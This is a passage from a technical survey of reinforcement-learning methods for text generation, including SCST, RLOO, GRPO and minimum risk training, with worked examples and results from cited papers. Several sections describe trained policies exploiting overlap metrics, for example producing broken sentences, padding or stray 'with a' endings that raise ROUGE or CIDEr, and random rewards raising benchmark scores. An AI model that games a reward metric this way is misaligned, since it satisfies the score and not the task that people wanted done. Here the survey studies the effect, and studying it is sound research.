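The samples in a group may repeat each other, especially if the policy is confident, and a repeated text adds nothing to the comparison. *Estimating Gradients for Discrete Random Variables by Sampling without Replacement* (Kool, van Hoof and Welling, 2020) therefore draws only distinct outputs and reweights them to keep the estimate unbiased. With four samples from a model with 100 possible outputs, this lowered the logarithm of the gradient's variance from 6.65 to 6.29. With 10²⁰ possible outputs, it fell only from 7.06 to 7.05, presumably because repeats almost never occurred. In route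 planning, the new method beat both the ordinary leave-one-out baseline and a greedy baseline when all three drew the same total number of samples. Drawing several samples for one input also saves computation, because the part of the network that processes the input runs only once.

Kool and colleagues found the same kind of comparison in minimum risk training, an older method from machine translation. This method rescales the probabilities of a set of texts to add up to one, then maximises the set's average score, weighted by those probabilities. They proved that its gradient contains this weighted average as a built-in baseline, although the gradient estimate is biased.

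Some captioning systems compare the outputs of beam search instead of random samples. *Towards Retrieval-Augmented Architectures for Image Captioning* (Sarto, Cornia and colleagues, 2024) uses the mean CIDEr score of the five captions found by beam search as the baseline. Beam search returns distinct captions, but they aren't random draws from the policy, so the proof that the update follows the gradient of expected reward doesn't apply. The CIDEr stage was also slow, taking four days for a standard Transformer on two graphics cards, compared with about 24 hours for cross-entropy training.

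### ReMax, RLOO and the KL penalty

Language-model researchers adopted both baselines, with a learned reward model in place of the caption metric. ReMax uses the greedy baseline, and RLOO (REINFORCE leave-one-out) uses the same baseline as Luo. Ahmadian and colleagues, who tested RLOO on language models in 2024, added a penalty for moving away from the starting policy *p*₀:

$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)}{p_0(y \mid x)}$$

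The average of the logarithm over the policy's samples is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much two probability distributions differ. β sets the strength of the penalty. According to Ahmadian and colleagues, language models trained on a reward model lose coherence without the penalty.

Suppose training on ROUGE-L has made candidate C, the sentence with the broken ending, ten times as likely as it was at the start, while the probability of candidate A hasn't changed. A KL penalty with β = 0.05 subtracts 0.05 × log 10, or 0.115, from C's reward. This lowers it from 0.857 to 0.742, below A's 0.833, and the policy stops moving towards C. But the penalty depends only on how far the policy has moved, so a correct sentence that had become ten times as likely would lose the same amount. The KL penalty therefore limits how far a policy can exploit a metric, but it doesn't improve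 the metric.

It also requires a second network, the frozen starting policy. PPO can need four networks: the policy, the starting policy, the critic and the reward model. RLOO doesn't need the critic. SCST with CIDEr as the reward needs only the policy, because an ordinary program computes the score.

Ahmadian and colleagues used GPT-4 to compare the models' outputs with existing summaries of online posts or existing answers in a dialogue. The table gives the percentage of comparisons each method won. The column headings name the language models, both of which have about 7 billion parameters.

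| Method | Summaries, Pythia | Dialogue, Pythia | Dialogue, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 67.6 | 29.2 | 32.0 |
| REINFORCE, running average as baseline | 70.7 | 37.9 | 55.3 |
| RLOO, 2 samples | 74.2 | 47.6 | 62.2 |
| RLOO, 4 samples | 77.9 | 43.7 | 64.1 |

RLOO with four samples beat single-sample REINFORCE by 5.8 to 8.8 points, but it also generated four times as many texts per prompt, so the baseline may not explain the whole gain. Going from two samples to four raised the average over the three tests only from 61.3 to 61.9. RLOO's large lead over PPO on Llama is also hard to take at face value, because PPO's answers there averaged 17 tokens and RLOO's 61. Ahmadian and colleagues didn't try BLEU or ROUGE as the reward.

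They also compared RLOO with a method that draws the same number of samples, keeps only the best and trains on it with cross-entropy. That method averaged 56.1 with two samples and 59.5 with four. Learning from the bad samples as well as the best one therefore seems to help.

### What GRPO adds

Researchers at the Chinese company DeepSeek introduced GRPO for mathematical reasoning. It subtracts the mean reward of the whole group and then divides by the group's standard deviation σ, a measure of how far the rewards spread:

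$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \bar{r}}{\sigma}$$

The table treats the four candidates as one group.

| Sentence | ROUGE-L | Minus group mean | Leave-one-out | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: the cat sat on a mat | 0.833 | +0.119 | +0.159 | +0.54 |
| B: the dog sat on the mat | 0.833 | +0.119 | +0.159 | +0.54 |
| C: the cat sat on the mat and the | 0.857 | +0.143 | +0.190 | +0.65 |
| D: a cat lay on a rug | 0.333 | −0.381 | −0.508 | −1.73 |

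The leave-one-out advantages are 4/3 times the mean-centred ones. GRPO's are about 4.5 times the mean-centred ones, because GRPO divides those by the standard deviation σ, which is 0.22 here. All three methods rank the sentences identically.

GRPO also takes over clipping from PPO. Generating text is slow, so GRPO can use one batch of samples for several updates, during which the policy drifts away from the version that wrote them. Liang writes the objective for captions as

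$$\frac{1}{G} \sum_{i=1}^{G} \Big[ \min\big(\rho_i A_i,\; \mathrm{clip}(\rho_i, 1-\epsilon, 1+\epsilon)\, A_i\big) - \beta D_i \Big], \qquad \rho_i = \frac{p_\theta(y_i \mid x)}{p_{\text{old}}(y_i \mid x)}$$

The ratio ρ compares a caption's current probability with its probability when the policy wrote it. Suppose ε is 0.2 and a caption has a positive advantage. Once the caption has become 20% more likely, the clipped term stops growing and the caption no longer contributes to its gradient. The same happens to a caption with a negative advantage once it has become 20% less likely. SCST makes one update per sample, so ρ is always 1 and clipping would have no effect. Ahmadian and colleagues found that PPO's loss was clipped less than 5% of the time in their experiments, and that removing clipping slightly improved the results.

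The last term is GRPO's KL penalty, which is part of the loss rather than the reward. The penalty is *D* = *u* − log *u* − 1, where *u* is the caption's probability under the starting policy divided by its probability under the current policy. It is zero if the two probabilities are equal and positive otherwise. A caption that has become twice as likely adds 0.19β to the loss, and one that has become half as likely adds 0.31β.

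The methods differ from SCST as follows.

| Method | Baseline | Additions to SCST |
|---|---|---|
| ReMax | Reward of the greedy text | Learned reward model |
| Luo's variant | Mean of the other samples | None besides the baseline |
| RLOO | Mean of the other samples | Learned reward model, KL penalty in the reward |
| GRPO | Mean of the whole group | Division by σ, clipping, KL penalty in the loss |

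All of them are still REINFORCE with a baseline at their core, and any of them can use BLEU or CIDEr as the reward.

### The objection to dividing by the spread

Dividing by σ gives every group the same average squared advantage, whether its scores differ widely or hardly at all. This prevents inputs with a wide range of scores from dominating the update, but it also magnifies tiny differences. Suppose a group contains only A, B and C. Their mean-centred advantages are −0.008, −0.008 and +0.016, and σ is 0.011. After the division, the advantages are −0.71, −0.71 and +1.41. C still scores 0.024 higher than A on ROUGE-L, but the gap between their advantages is 2.12, compared with 0.11 when the group included D. GRPO would therefore strongly reinforce two stray words at the end of a sentence.

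Overlap metrics seem especially prone to this because they produce many small differences that mean little. Pass-or-fail rewards often produce exact ties instead, so every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from the group. If a model solves a problem 90% of the time, 59% of groups of five samples will tie. DAPO, a later variant, leaves out such groups, as *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number* (2026) describes.

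Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, argued that dividing by the standard deviation of the group's rewards biases training towards questions that are very easy or very hard. Their alternative, Dr. GRPO ("GRPO done right"), only subtracts the group mean. Its advantages are the leave-one-out advantages times (*G* − 1)/*G*, so its estimator is the same as Luo's up to a constant factor.

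*What Broke & Why* (2026) illustrates the bias with a group of eight answers, seven right and one wrong. The wrong answer gets an advantage of −2.65, while in an evenly split group every advantage is +1 or −1. However, the 7–1 group still has less influence overall. For pass-or-fail rewards, the update is the difference between the average gradients of the right and wrong answers, multiplied by σ (the standard deviation of the group's rewards) under GRPO and by σ² without the division by σ. The 7–1 group therefore has 66% of the weight of an even split under GRPO, compared with 44% without the division.

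The division also changes what training maximises. With large groups and pass-or-fail rewards, GRPO follows the gradient of 2 arcsin √*p* instead of the success rate *p*, according to *GRPO, Dr. GRPO, and DAPO Are Three Operations on One Number*. Increasing *p* by one percentage point raises this objective five times as much at a success rate of 99% as at 50%. With BLEU as the reward, GRPO likewise no longer maximises average BLEU, because inputs whose samples have similar scores count for more.

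Liu and colleagues also object that the usual GRPO loss divides each text's contribution by its number of tokens. If D had 12 tokens instead of six, each token's share of its −1.73 advantage would be −0.14 instead of −0.29, so longer bad texts get a smaller penalty per token. Among good texts, shorter ones get a larger push per token, and *Reinforcement Learning for LLM Post-Training* (2024) accordingly warns of a bias towards short outputs. Dr. GRPO removes this division too. The problem should be minor for captions, which vary little in length, and Liang's formula doesn't contain the division.

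### What a group reveals about single words

A group gives slightly better information about individual words than a single sample. The mean-centred advantages add up to zero, so if all the samples start with the same words, the updates for those words cancel. In the group of A, B and C, the opening "the" gets no net update. With one sample and a greedy baseline, its probability would rise or fall with the rest of the sentence.

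The updates stop cancelling at the first word on which the samples differ. "Cat" then becomes slightly more likely relative to "dog", but only because C scores higher for its extra words. From that point on, each word is given the advantage of its whole text, as in REINFORCE. Mishra and colleagues call this uniform credit the main limitation of GRPO for multi-step reasoning.

Mishra and colleagues also measured how much new information larger groups provide. While training a 4-billion-parameter model on school mathematics problems, they recorded the gradient from each sample in groups of two, four and eight. They calculated the effective rank of these gradients, roughly the number of independent directions among them. It was about two for every group size. That is unavoidable with two samples, but with eight the rank could have been as high as seven. Larger groups still learned faster, which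 they attribute to a better estimate of the direction from wrong answers to right ones. On this evidence, more samples make the update more accurate but don't solve the problem of credit assignment.

### GRPO against SCST on captions

Liang compared SCST and GRPO directly in 2025, with CIDEr as the reward for both. The captioning model was small, with a pretrained image network (ResNet50) and a single-layer Transformer decoder. After 20 epochs of cross-entropy training, one copy trained for 20 more epochs with SCST and another for five with GRPO, using groups of five captions. The table gives test scores with beam search. The SPICE metric compares the objects, attributes and relations mentioned in captions.

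| Data and metric | Cross-entropy | SCST | GRPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| MSCOCO, CIDEr | 84.3 | 97.6 | 100.0 |
| MSCOCO, BLEU-4 | 26.8 | 30.5 | 31.4 |
| MSCOCO, METEOR | 23.7 | 23.8 | 24.4 |
| MSCOCO, SPICE | 16.4 | 16.4 | 17.1 |
| Flickr8k, CIDEr | 34.2 | 36.6 | 38.3 |
| Flickr8k, BLEU-4 | 14.8 | 16.4 | 16.7 |
| Flickr8k, METEOR | 17.2 | 16.4 | 17.5 |
| Flickr8k, SPICE | 10.9 | 10.6 | 11.1 |

GRPO scored higher than SCST on every metric, including METEOR and SPICE, which weren't the training reward. GRPO raised both slightly on each dataset, whereas SCST lowered them on Flickr8k. GRPO's training was also stable, while some SCST runs suddenly collapsed.

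We can't tell from the experiment which part of GRPO raised the score. SCST drew one caption per image and GRPO five, and GRPO also used division by σ, clipping and a KL penalty. GRPO led by 2.4 CIDEr points on MSCOCO, and Luo gained between 0.8 and 3.0 points by changing only the baseline, with five samples on both sides. Clipping and the KL penalty may therefore have added little to the score, although they could explain the stability. Liang reports one score per method, without repeated runs, and claims that GRPO's captions are more diverse but doesn't measure diversity.

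An epoch of GRPO involves more work than an epoch of SCST, so GRPO's five epochs are weaker evidence of efficiency than Liang suggests. Over the whole run, GRPO sampled 25 captions per image and SCST generated 40, half of them greedy, so GRPO needed somewhat less computation for generation. The computation needed for updates is less clear. Liang set GRPO's "update step" to 20. If this means 20 updates for each batch of samples, GRPO made 100 updates per batch of images over its five epochs, compared with 20 for SCST. Liang gives no training times that would show which method needed less computation overall.

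## Do the gains come from the reward?

REINFORCE and its variants learn from texts that the policy itself samples, and a pretrained policy mostly samples texts to which it already gives high probability. In *On the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, Choshen, Fox and colleagues (2019) argued that REINFORCE may therefore raise BLEU without learning much from the reward. They suspected that training makes the most likely tokens even more likely, whatever the reward, and that this sharpening, which they called the peakiness effect, improves the score.

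### How far REINFORCE can lift a token

Choshen and colleagues first simulated a policy that chose a single token from a vocabulary of 30,715, with starting probabilities taken from a real translation model. One target token earned a reward of 2, the ten tokens most likely at the start earned 1, and all others earned nothing. The target became the most probable token within 100,000 updates only if it started in second place. If it started below fourth place, its probability hardly rose even after a million updates, about as many as they estimated for a real training run.

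Meanwhile, the policy's entropy, a measure of how widely it spreads probability across tokens, fell from 3 to about 0.001. By then the policy was drawing the same token almost every time and had practically stopped exploring.

The rewards made the task harder than necessary. Most tokens the policy sampled earned at least 1, so training made them more likely even though a better token existed. Choshen and colleagues noted that REINFORCE converged faster in their simulations when the rewards were centred on zero, as they would be with a good baseline.

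In the real translation model, the correct next token was already the top choice in about two thirds of positions and ranked fourth or lower in about half of the rest. If the simulation is a good guide, REINFORCE could correct the model's choice in at most about one position in six.

### Training on a constant reward

Choshen and colleagues used REINFORCE with BLEU as the reward to train a Transformer for German–English translation, which raised its test score from 30.31 to 30.73. When they repeated the training with a constant reward of 1 for every translation, good or bad, the score rose to 30.72. The average entropy of the next-token probabilities fell from 3.45 to 2.82 after training on BLEU. Both rewards changed the ranks of the correct tokens in similar ways: a few moved from second place to first, and there was little consistent movement elsewhere in the top ten.

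A constant reward makes every sampled translation more likely, which amounts to cross-entropy training on the model's own output. The expected update is zero, but each single update still changes the policy. Suppose the policy gives "the" a probability of 0.9 and "a" 0.1. Before scaling by the learning rate, the logit of "the" rises by 0.1 in nine draws out of ten and falls by 0.9 in the tenth. Most updates therefore sharpen the policy, although the rare ones that flatten it are much larger. In the simulation, one update with a constant reward lowered the average entropy from 2.9 to 2.85.

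It's less clear how sharpening would raise BLEU. If sharpening leaves each token's rank unchanged, greedy decoding produces the same text. Beam search can produce a different text because it compares the probabilities of whole sequences. Choshen and colleagues didn't separate this effect from that of the small changes in rank.

They also found that the translation model stopped improving when they subtracted a constant baseline that made the expected reward zero. In theory such a baseline leaves the expected gradient unchanged, so they took the failure as a hint that the improvement had come from something other than the reward.

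### Minimum risk training

Choshen and colleagues also criticised minimum risk training, the older translation method that maximises a weighted average score over a set of texts. Shen, Cheng and colleagues (2015), in *Minimum Risk Training for Neural Machine Translation*, had adapted it to neural networks. Their set *S* contains the reference and up to 100 translations sampled from the policy, without duplicates. The objective uses the rescaled probabilities *Q* as weights:

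$$\tilde R(\theta) = \sum_{y \in S} Q(y)\, r(y, y^*), \qquad Q(y) = \frac{p_\theta(y \mid x)^{\alpha}}{\sum_{y' \in S} p_\theta(y' \mid x)^{\alpha}}$$

The exponent α controls how much the more probable translations dominate. Shen and colleagues got the best results with α = 0.005, which almost equalises the weights. A translation 22,000 times as probable as another gets only about 5% more weight. Raising α to 0.1 lowered BLEU dramatically.

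Minimum risk training raised BLEU from 30.70 to 37.34 on the Chinese–English validation set, from 29.88 to 31.30 on English–French and from 16.45 to 18.02 on English–German. The Chinese–English data had four references per sentence instead of one, which may partly explain the larger gain. Two people also compared translations of 100 Chinese sentences without knowing which system had produced them. One preferred minimum risk training in 54% of cases and cross-entropy training in 22%, and the other preferred them in 53% and 25%.

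However, maximising the average over a rescaled sample isn't the same as maximising the policy's expected reward. Choshen and colleagues proved this with a policy that has three possible outputs and one adjustable weight, θ, between 0 and 0.5.

| Output | Probability | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| a | θ | 1 |
| b | 2θ² | 0 |
| c | 1 − θ − 2θ² | 0.5 |

The expected reward is 0.5 + 0.5θ − θ², which peaks at θ = 0.25. Raising θ makes the good output a more likely, but it also makes the worthless output b more likely, and beyond 0.25 the harm outweighs the benefit. Minimum risk training with two samples and α = 1 raises θ to about 0.295 because, when the sample contains only a and c, the rescaled average leaves out b and the update does not account for b becoming more likely.

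In this example the error barely lowers the expected reward, which is 0.5605 at θ = 0.295 and 0.5625 at the peak. Choshen and colleagues point out that a different parametrisation can place the two values of θ arbitrarily far apart, but the gap in reward matters more for translation quality, and the example gives no reason to expect a large one. The proof shows that the method lacks REINFORCE's guarantee, but not that it works badly in practice. The section "Does the text stay faithful to its source?" covers the method's effect on invented content.

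### What changes with a centred baseline

A constant reward can't train an SCST policy. If every caption scores 1, for example, the sampled and greedy captions get the same reward, so the advantage is zero and the policy's parameters don't change. The same holds for a leave-one-out baseline or a group mean. A constant reward has no effect in minimum risk training either, because the weights *Q* add up to one and the objective stays at 1. As it stands, the translation experiment therefore can't explain the gains from these methods.

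Captioning results also show directly that the choice of reward matters. Rennie and colleagues trained four versions of one model, each on a different metric. Each version scored best on its own metric, and training on METEOR even lowered CIDEr. If the gains came from sharpening regardless of the reward, all four should have changed similarly. The headline-generation models of Ranzato and colleagues also differed depending on their reward.

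Still, a real reward can also sharpen the policy, because the expected reward is highest when the policy gives all its probability to the text with the best score, or to several texts that tie for it. If the policy can write only the four example sentences, its highest possible average ROUGE-L is 0.857, which it reaches by always writing C, the sentence with the broken ending.

Sharpening should also begin early. Chen, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Exploration vs Exploitation*, quote an approximation for the change in entropy after one update:

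$$\Delta H \approx -\mathrm{Cov}\big(\log p_\theta(y \mid x),\, A(x, y)\big)$$

Entropy falls if more probable texts tend to have higher advantages *A*. They usually do for a decent pretrained captioner, so a fall in entropy is not evidence that the reward had no effect on the policy.

SCST captioners show signs of this. In the examples from Rennie and colleagues, the SCST models were more confident in their captions than the cross-entropy models. Beam search also helped them less, as expected if the policy gave fewer alternatives a serious probability.

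*Describing like humans* (2019) studied the loss of variety by comparing several captions for the same image. Its diversity measure uses the singular values of a table of CIDEr similarities between every pair of captions. These values indicate how many separate topics the captions cover. With two captions, the second value is zero if they are identical and equal to the first if they have nothing in common. *Goal-driven text descriptions for images* (2021) summarises the main result as a trade-off between diversity and accuracy in existing captioning models. Training on a mixture of CIDEr reward and cross-entropy can move a model along this trade-off, depending on the weights. The loss of variety may not matter to a user who needs one caption, but it matters when a system offers several.

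### The reply from domain adaptation

Kiegeland and Kreutzer (2021), in *Revisiting the Weaknesses of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*, suspected that Choshen and colleagues had tested REINFORCE in a setting where the model had little left to learn. They compared two German–English models. The in-domain model had already trained with cross-entropy on the TED-talk data later used for REINFORCE. The cross-domain model had trained on 3.9 million sentence pairs from the WMT15 evaluation campaign, so the talks were new to it. They then trained both models with REINFORCE, using BLEU to reward their translations of about 159,000 sentences from the talks.

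They also varied the exploration and the scale of the rewards. They controlled exploration through the temperature, a number that divides the logits before sampling. A temperature of 1.2 turns probabilities of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 into 0.56, 0.31 and 0.13, which produces more varied samples. A temperature of 0.8 turns them into 0.65, 0.28 and 0.07. They adjusted the rewards by either mapping each batch to a range from −0.5 to 0.5 or subtracting a running average of past rewards, both of which allow negative rewards.

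The table gives test BLEU with a beam of five, averaged over three runs for the trained versions. The percentages are the increases in the average probability of the top token.

| Training | In-domain BLEU | Top token | Cross-domain BLEU | Top token |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretrained model | 34.12 | | 20.35 | |
| Constant reward | 34.13 | +1% | 20.35 | +115% |
| BLEU reward | 34.24 | +25% | 22.62 | +89% |
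| BLEU, temperature 1.2 | 34.15 | +17% | 21.58 | +79% |
| BLEU, temperature 0.8 | 34.26 | +30% | 23.82 | +95% |
| BLEU, rescaled | 34.30 | +24% | 23.50 | +88% |
| BLEU, running average subtracted | 34.40 | +28% | 24.53 | +95% |
| Running average, temperature 0.95 | 34.51 | +30% | 24.86 | +95% |
| Minimum risk training, 5 samples | 34.68 | +33% | 27.08 | +104% |
| Cross-entropy on the references | | | 29.38 | +25% |

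The in-domain gains were at most 0.6 BLEU points, about the size of the gain that Choshen and colleagues reported. Across domains, training with the BLEU reward gained up to 4.5 points with REINFORCE and 6.7 with minimum risk training. Training with the constant reward gained nothing, although it sharpened the policy more than any other method. It lowered the average probability of the correct next token by 0.12, whereas the BLEU reward raised it by about 0.10. The constant reward gained only 0.09 points when the learning rate was ten times lower.

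Kiegeland and Kreutzer concluded that sharpening alone can't explain the gains, and the cross-domain results support this. Among the versions trained on BLEU, the sharper ones tended to score higher, but sharpening seems to accompany learning from BLEU without causing it. Cross-entropy training on the references scored highest with much less sharpening, and the constant reward sharpened the policy without any benefit.

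The effect of exploration was less uniform. In-domain, a higher temperature moved more correct tokens out of the lowest ranks, so rare tokens can rise after all. Across domains, a higher temperature lowered BLEU by a point, while a lower one raised it by more than a point. Kiegeland and Kreutzer attributed this to the model's unfamiliarity with the new data. Presumably, too many of the samples drawn at the higher temperature were poor translations.

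Their results also conflict with the earlier ones on centring the reward. Subtracting the running average was among the most useful changes, whereas Choshen and colleagues had found that a centred reward prevented learning. The different data and training settings may explain this, but neither experiment isolates the cause. It is also unclear why a constant reward gained 0.41 points in 2019 and 0.01 in the in-domain test of 2021.

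How useful the cross-domain gains are in practice depends on where the rewards come from. BLEU requires reference translations, and training on those directly gives higher scores. Kiegeland and Kreutzer used BLEU to simulate human ratings, which could guide training where no references exist.

### Which training choices mattered

A year before the critique, Wu, Tian and colleagues (2018) tested REINFORCE on stronger models and much more data in *A Study of Reinforcement Learning for Neural Machine Translation*. They used 4.5 million sentence pairs for English–German and about 24 million for Chinese and English, and ran each setting at least five times.

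| Training | English–German | English–Chinese | Chinese–English |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 27.02 | 34.12 | 24.29 |
| REINFORCE on beam-search outputs | 27.06 | 34.25 | 24.42 |
| REINFORCE on random samples | 27.22 | 34.46 | 24.70 |
| Random samples with reward shaping | 27.23 | 34.47 | 24.72 |
| Random samples with shaping and a learned baseline | 27.25 | 34.43 | 24.73 |
| Random samples with shaping, plus cross-entropy | 27.48 | 34.63 | 25.04 |

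Random samples worked better than beam-search outputs, which tend to resemble one another. Reward shaping and the learned baseline made almost no difference. Wu and colleagues suggested that the pretrained model concentrates its probability so strongly that one sample represents its output well. Kiegeland and Kreutzer also found no benefit from a learned baseline, though a simpler running-average baseline did help.

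The most useful addition was the cross-entropy objective, at a weight of 0.3, which brought the total gain over the starting model to between 0.5 and 0.8 points. But Wu and colleagues did not run a control with a constant reward, and their gains from REINFORCE alone, 0.2 to 0.4 points, are no larger than those Choshen and colleagues got from a constant reward. Extra text also helped more than the reward did. Adding sentences without human translations raised the Chinese–English score from 24.29 to 26.13 with cross-entropy alone, and REINFORCE then added another 0.6.

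### Random rewards for language models

The same question arose in 2025 in research on mathematical reasoning with pass-or-fail rewards. Shao, Li and colleagues (*Spurious Rewards*, 2025) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B with GRPO and replaced the correct rewards with coin flips. Accuracy on the MATH-500 benchmark still rose by 21.4 percentage points, compared with 29.1 for correct rewards. Rewarding answers that matched a wrong solution raised it by 24.1 points. A constant reward changed nothing, as expected, because GRPO subtracts the group's mean reward from each answer's reward, which leaves zero.

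Shao and colleagues traced much of the gain to the model's existing tendency to write Python code in its solutions. Before training, it did so in 65% of them, making up the output because it couldn't run the code. Solutions with code were correct 60.9% of the time, compared with 28.0% for the others. Training on random rewards raised the share of solutions with code to 95.6%. Making the model begin by stating that it would use Python raised accuracy from 49.4% to 64.4% without any training. Chandak, Goel and Prabhu object to comparisons with low starting scores in this literature and argue that reinforcement learning should at least beat prompting, which requires no training.

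The effect depends heavily on the model. Random rewards mostly gave Llama and OLMo models no gain or made them worse. *Mirage or Method?* finds that the deciding factor is whether the pretrained model is already strong at the task, measured by whether it finds a correct answer within several attempts.

Memorised test questions are another possible explanation. *Reasoning or Memorization?* (2025) attributes unreliable results of this kind to contaminated training data, and *Spurious Rewards Paradox* (2026) identifies layers in the network that switch it from reasoning to recalling memorised answers. Chen and colleagues argue that contamination can't fully explain the gains, because a Llama model also improved under random rewards. But the Llama result is weak evidence, since they report that its base model and its teacher were both contaminated with MATH-500.

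Random rewards shouldn't favour any answer on average, so Shao and colleagues looked for a bias in GRPO itself. They suggested that it came from clipping, which usually limits a rise in a token's probability to 20%. A token with a probability of 0.1 reaches that limit at 0.12, but one with a probability of 0.9 never reaches it, because the limit would be 1.08. Likely tokens can therefore rise more than unlikely ones. When they turned clipping off, the gains from random rewards were no longer reliable.

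Chen and colleagues dispute this explanation. In their runs with the same model, clipping affected at most 0.2% of tokens, and accuracy often rose without clipping and sometimes fell with it. Clipping lowered entropy, but lower entropy didn't consistently bring higher accuracy. They propose instead that random rewards do less damage to strong models, because fewer wrong answers receive a reward. Their formulas explain why strong models train more smoothly, but not why they improve. If 12 of 16 sampled answers are correct, correct rewards would give those 12 a total mean-centred advantage of 3. Random rewards reduce that total by 3 on average, which leaves no signal.

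Oertell, Zhan and colleagues found that when rewards were random, performance stayed flat under REINFORCE with a leave-one-out baseline, as theory predicts, but could drift considerably up or down under GRPO and PPO. In a simple choice problem without any language, GRPO favoured options that were already likely, while plain REINFORCE didn't.

These results don't mean that reinforcement learning only brings out what a model can already do. The OLMo models improved substantially with correct rewards but not with random or incorrect ones. Correct rewards also had a clear advantage on problems from the 2025 AIME, which were published after the models' training data was collected. Weak and spurious rewards changed the Qwen model's score on those problems by only −0.4 to +4.5 points. Correct rewards still raised accuracy when Shao and colleagues withheld the reward from every solution containing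 code.

SCST is less exposed to such effects than GRPO. Clipping never applies to it, and a random reward would leave its expected update at zero, though some random drift would remain. For a choice between two options under random rewards without clipping, Chen and colleagues calculate that entropy falls on average if the likelier option has a probability below 0.824 and rises if it is above. The same threshold applies to plain REINFORCE with a constant reward, so even there a policy that already strongly favors one option wouldn't keep concentrating on it on average.

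The tasks also differ. A mathematics model can gain many points by switching to a solution method it can already use, because only the final answer counts. With BLEU and CIDEr, a small change in wording usually changes the score only slightly. A captioning model might still gain in a similar way, for example by switching to a stock style that scores well on most images. The 2026 version of *Spurious Rewards* recommends runs with spurious rewards as a standard control. The captioning experiments of Rennie and colleagues, Luo and Liang had no such control, though it would only require replacing the CIDEr score with a random number.

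## Does the text stay readable?

A policy can learn from its reward and still write worse text, because an overlap metric may give a broken sentence a higher score than a sound one. Paulus, Xiong and Socher (2017), in *A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, measured this effect in news summaries. They trained a recurrent network with cross-entropy on 287,000 CNN and Daily Mail articles, which averaged 632 tokens, with reference summaries of about 53 tokens. They then trained one copy further using SCST with ROUGE-L as the reward, and another using a mixture of SCST and cross-entropy.

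Human raters then judged summaries of 100 test articles without knowing which model had written them. Five people scored each summary from 1 to 10 for readability (how well written it was) and for relevance (how well it captured the important parts of the article).

| Training | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-2 | ROUGE-L | Readability | Relevance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cross-entropy | 38.30 | 14.81 | 35.49 | 6.76 | 7.14 |
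| SCST on ROUGE-L | 41.16 | 15.75 | 39.08 | 4.18 | 6.32 |
| Mixed | 39.87 | 15.82 | 36.90 | 7.04 | 7.45 |

SCST produced the highest ROUGE-1 and ROUGE-L scores and by far the least readable summaries. Relevance ratings fell much less, so the raters could apparently still find most of the important content.

One article reported that the racing driver Jenson Button missed the start of the Bahrain Grand Prix because of a technical fault. The SCST summary opens with two sound sentences copied almost word for word from the article, then breaks into fragments: "Lewis Hamilton has. In 11 races. . The race. To lead 2,000 laps." It ends with the single words "In" and "And". Yet it scored 50.0 on ROUGE-1, compared with 41.6 for the cross-entropy summary and 44.0 for the mixed one. The reference contains "Lewis Hamilton has", "race", "in" and "and", so these words all counted as matches.

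Paulus and colleagues found that the most common problem in the SCST summaries was short, cut-off sentences near the end. All three models used a decoding rule that stops any three-word sequence from appearing twice, but this rule can't prevent cut-off sentences.

The mixed model's summary of the same article is smoother but wrong. It says that "Button was his team mate in the 11 races in Bahrain". Button drove for a different team from Hamilton and Rosberg, and the article's 11 races were those since a collision in Belgium. A high readability rating therefore doesn't mean that a summary is accurate.

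### Why a little cross-entropy helps

The mixed loss is a weighted sum of the SCST loss and the cross-entropy loss:

$$L_{\text{mixed}} = \gamma\, L_{\text{SCST}} + (1 - \gamma)\, L_{\text{cross-entropy}}, \qquad \gamma = 0.9984$$

Paulus and colleagues reasoned that cross-entropy trains the network as a language model, and that a language model captures readability better than ROUGE. A cross-entropy weight of 0.0016 can still matter because the rewards for individual stray words are also tiny.

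Suppose a summary and its reference both have 53 tokens and share a common subsequence of 21, which gives a ROUGE-L of 0.396. The reference stops at this point. The policy can stop too, or it can add a stray word that has a 30% chance of lengthening the common subsequence. Adding the word raises the expected score by only 0.0019, but under SCST alone this is enough to push its probability *q* towards 1. With the mixed loss, the average push on the stray word's logit is

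$$q\,\big[\,0.9984 \times 0.0019 \times (1 - q) - 0.0016\,\big]$$

The first term comes from the reward and weakens as the policy becomes certain. The second comes from cross-entropy, which makes stopping more likely because the reference stops. The two balance when *q* is about 16%, so greedy decoding would end the summary there. If the stray word raised the score by less than 0.0016, its probability would fall towards zero. If it raised the score by 0.01, *q* would still climb to 84%, so the weight has to suit the size of the loophole. (The example assumes that ROUGE runs from 0 to 1 and that the policy faces the same choice after its own text as after the reference.)

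The mixed model kept 1.6 of the 2.9 ROUGE-1 points that SCST had gained and 1.4 of the 3.6 ROUGE-L points. On New York Times articles it kept nearly all of the gain, with a ROUGE-1 of 47.03 against 47.22 for SCST and 44.26 for cross-entropy. The human ratings, however, covered only CNN and Daily Mail articles. The mixed model's lead over cross-entropy in readability was only 0.28 points, and Paulus and colleagues reported no significance test. The ratings are good evidence that the mixed model restored the readability lost under SCST, but weaker evidence that its summaries were better written than those from cross-entropy alone.

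### How length earns reward

Paulus and colleagues also tried ROUGE-2 as the reward. The resulting summaries almost always reached the maximum length of 100 tokens, nearly twice the average length of the references, and often broke off mid-sentence.

If the reward was the F1 version of ROUGE-2 that they reported, an extra word raises the expected score when its chance of completing a matching two-word sequence is more than half the current score, as with ROUGE-L. At a score of 0.16, that threshold is 8%. A policy that keeps copying phrases from the article could well exceed it, since news summaries share many phrases with their articles. The policy would then score best by writing up to the length limit, even if that cuts off a sentence.

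The length penalty in CIDEr-D can encourage padding when the reference is long. Vedantam and colleagues clipped the counts of repeated n-grams to prevent this, but the clipping doesn't always work. *CIDEr-R* (2021) found that captioners trained with SCST on CIDEr-D tend to repeat words to lengthen their captions when the reference captions vary widely in length. One such caption, translated from Portuguese, reads "photo of a woman holding a book with books". The problem arose with social-media captions that had only one reference per image. The paper proposed a modified metric, also called CIDEr-R, which led to more descriptive captions.

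### Captions that end in "with a"

A generator stops by choosing a special end-of-sentence token, which scoring programs usually ignore because it isn't a word. When Rennie and colleagues left this token out of the CIDEr-D calculation, SCST learned to add fragments such as "with a" to its captions, despite the metric's safeguards. Counting the token as a word solved the problem.

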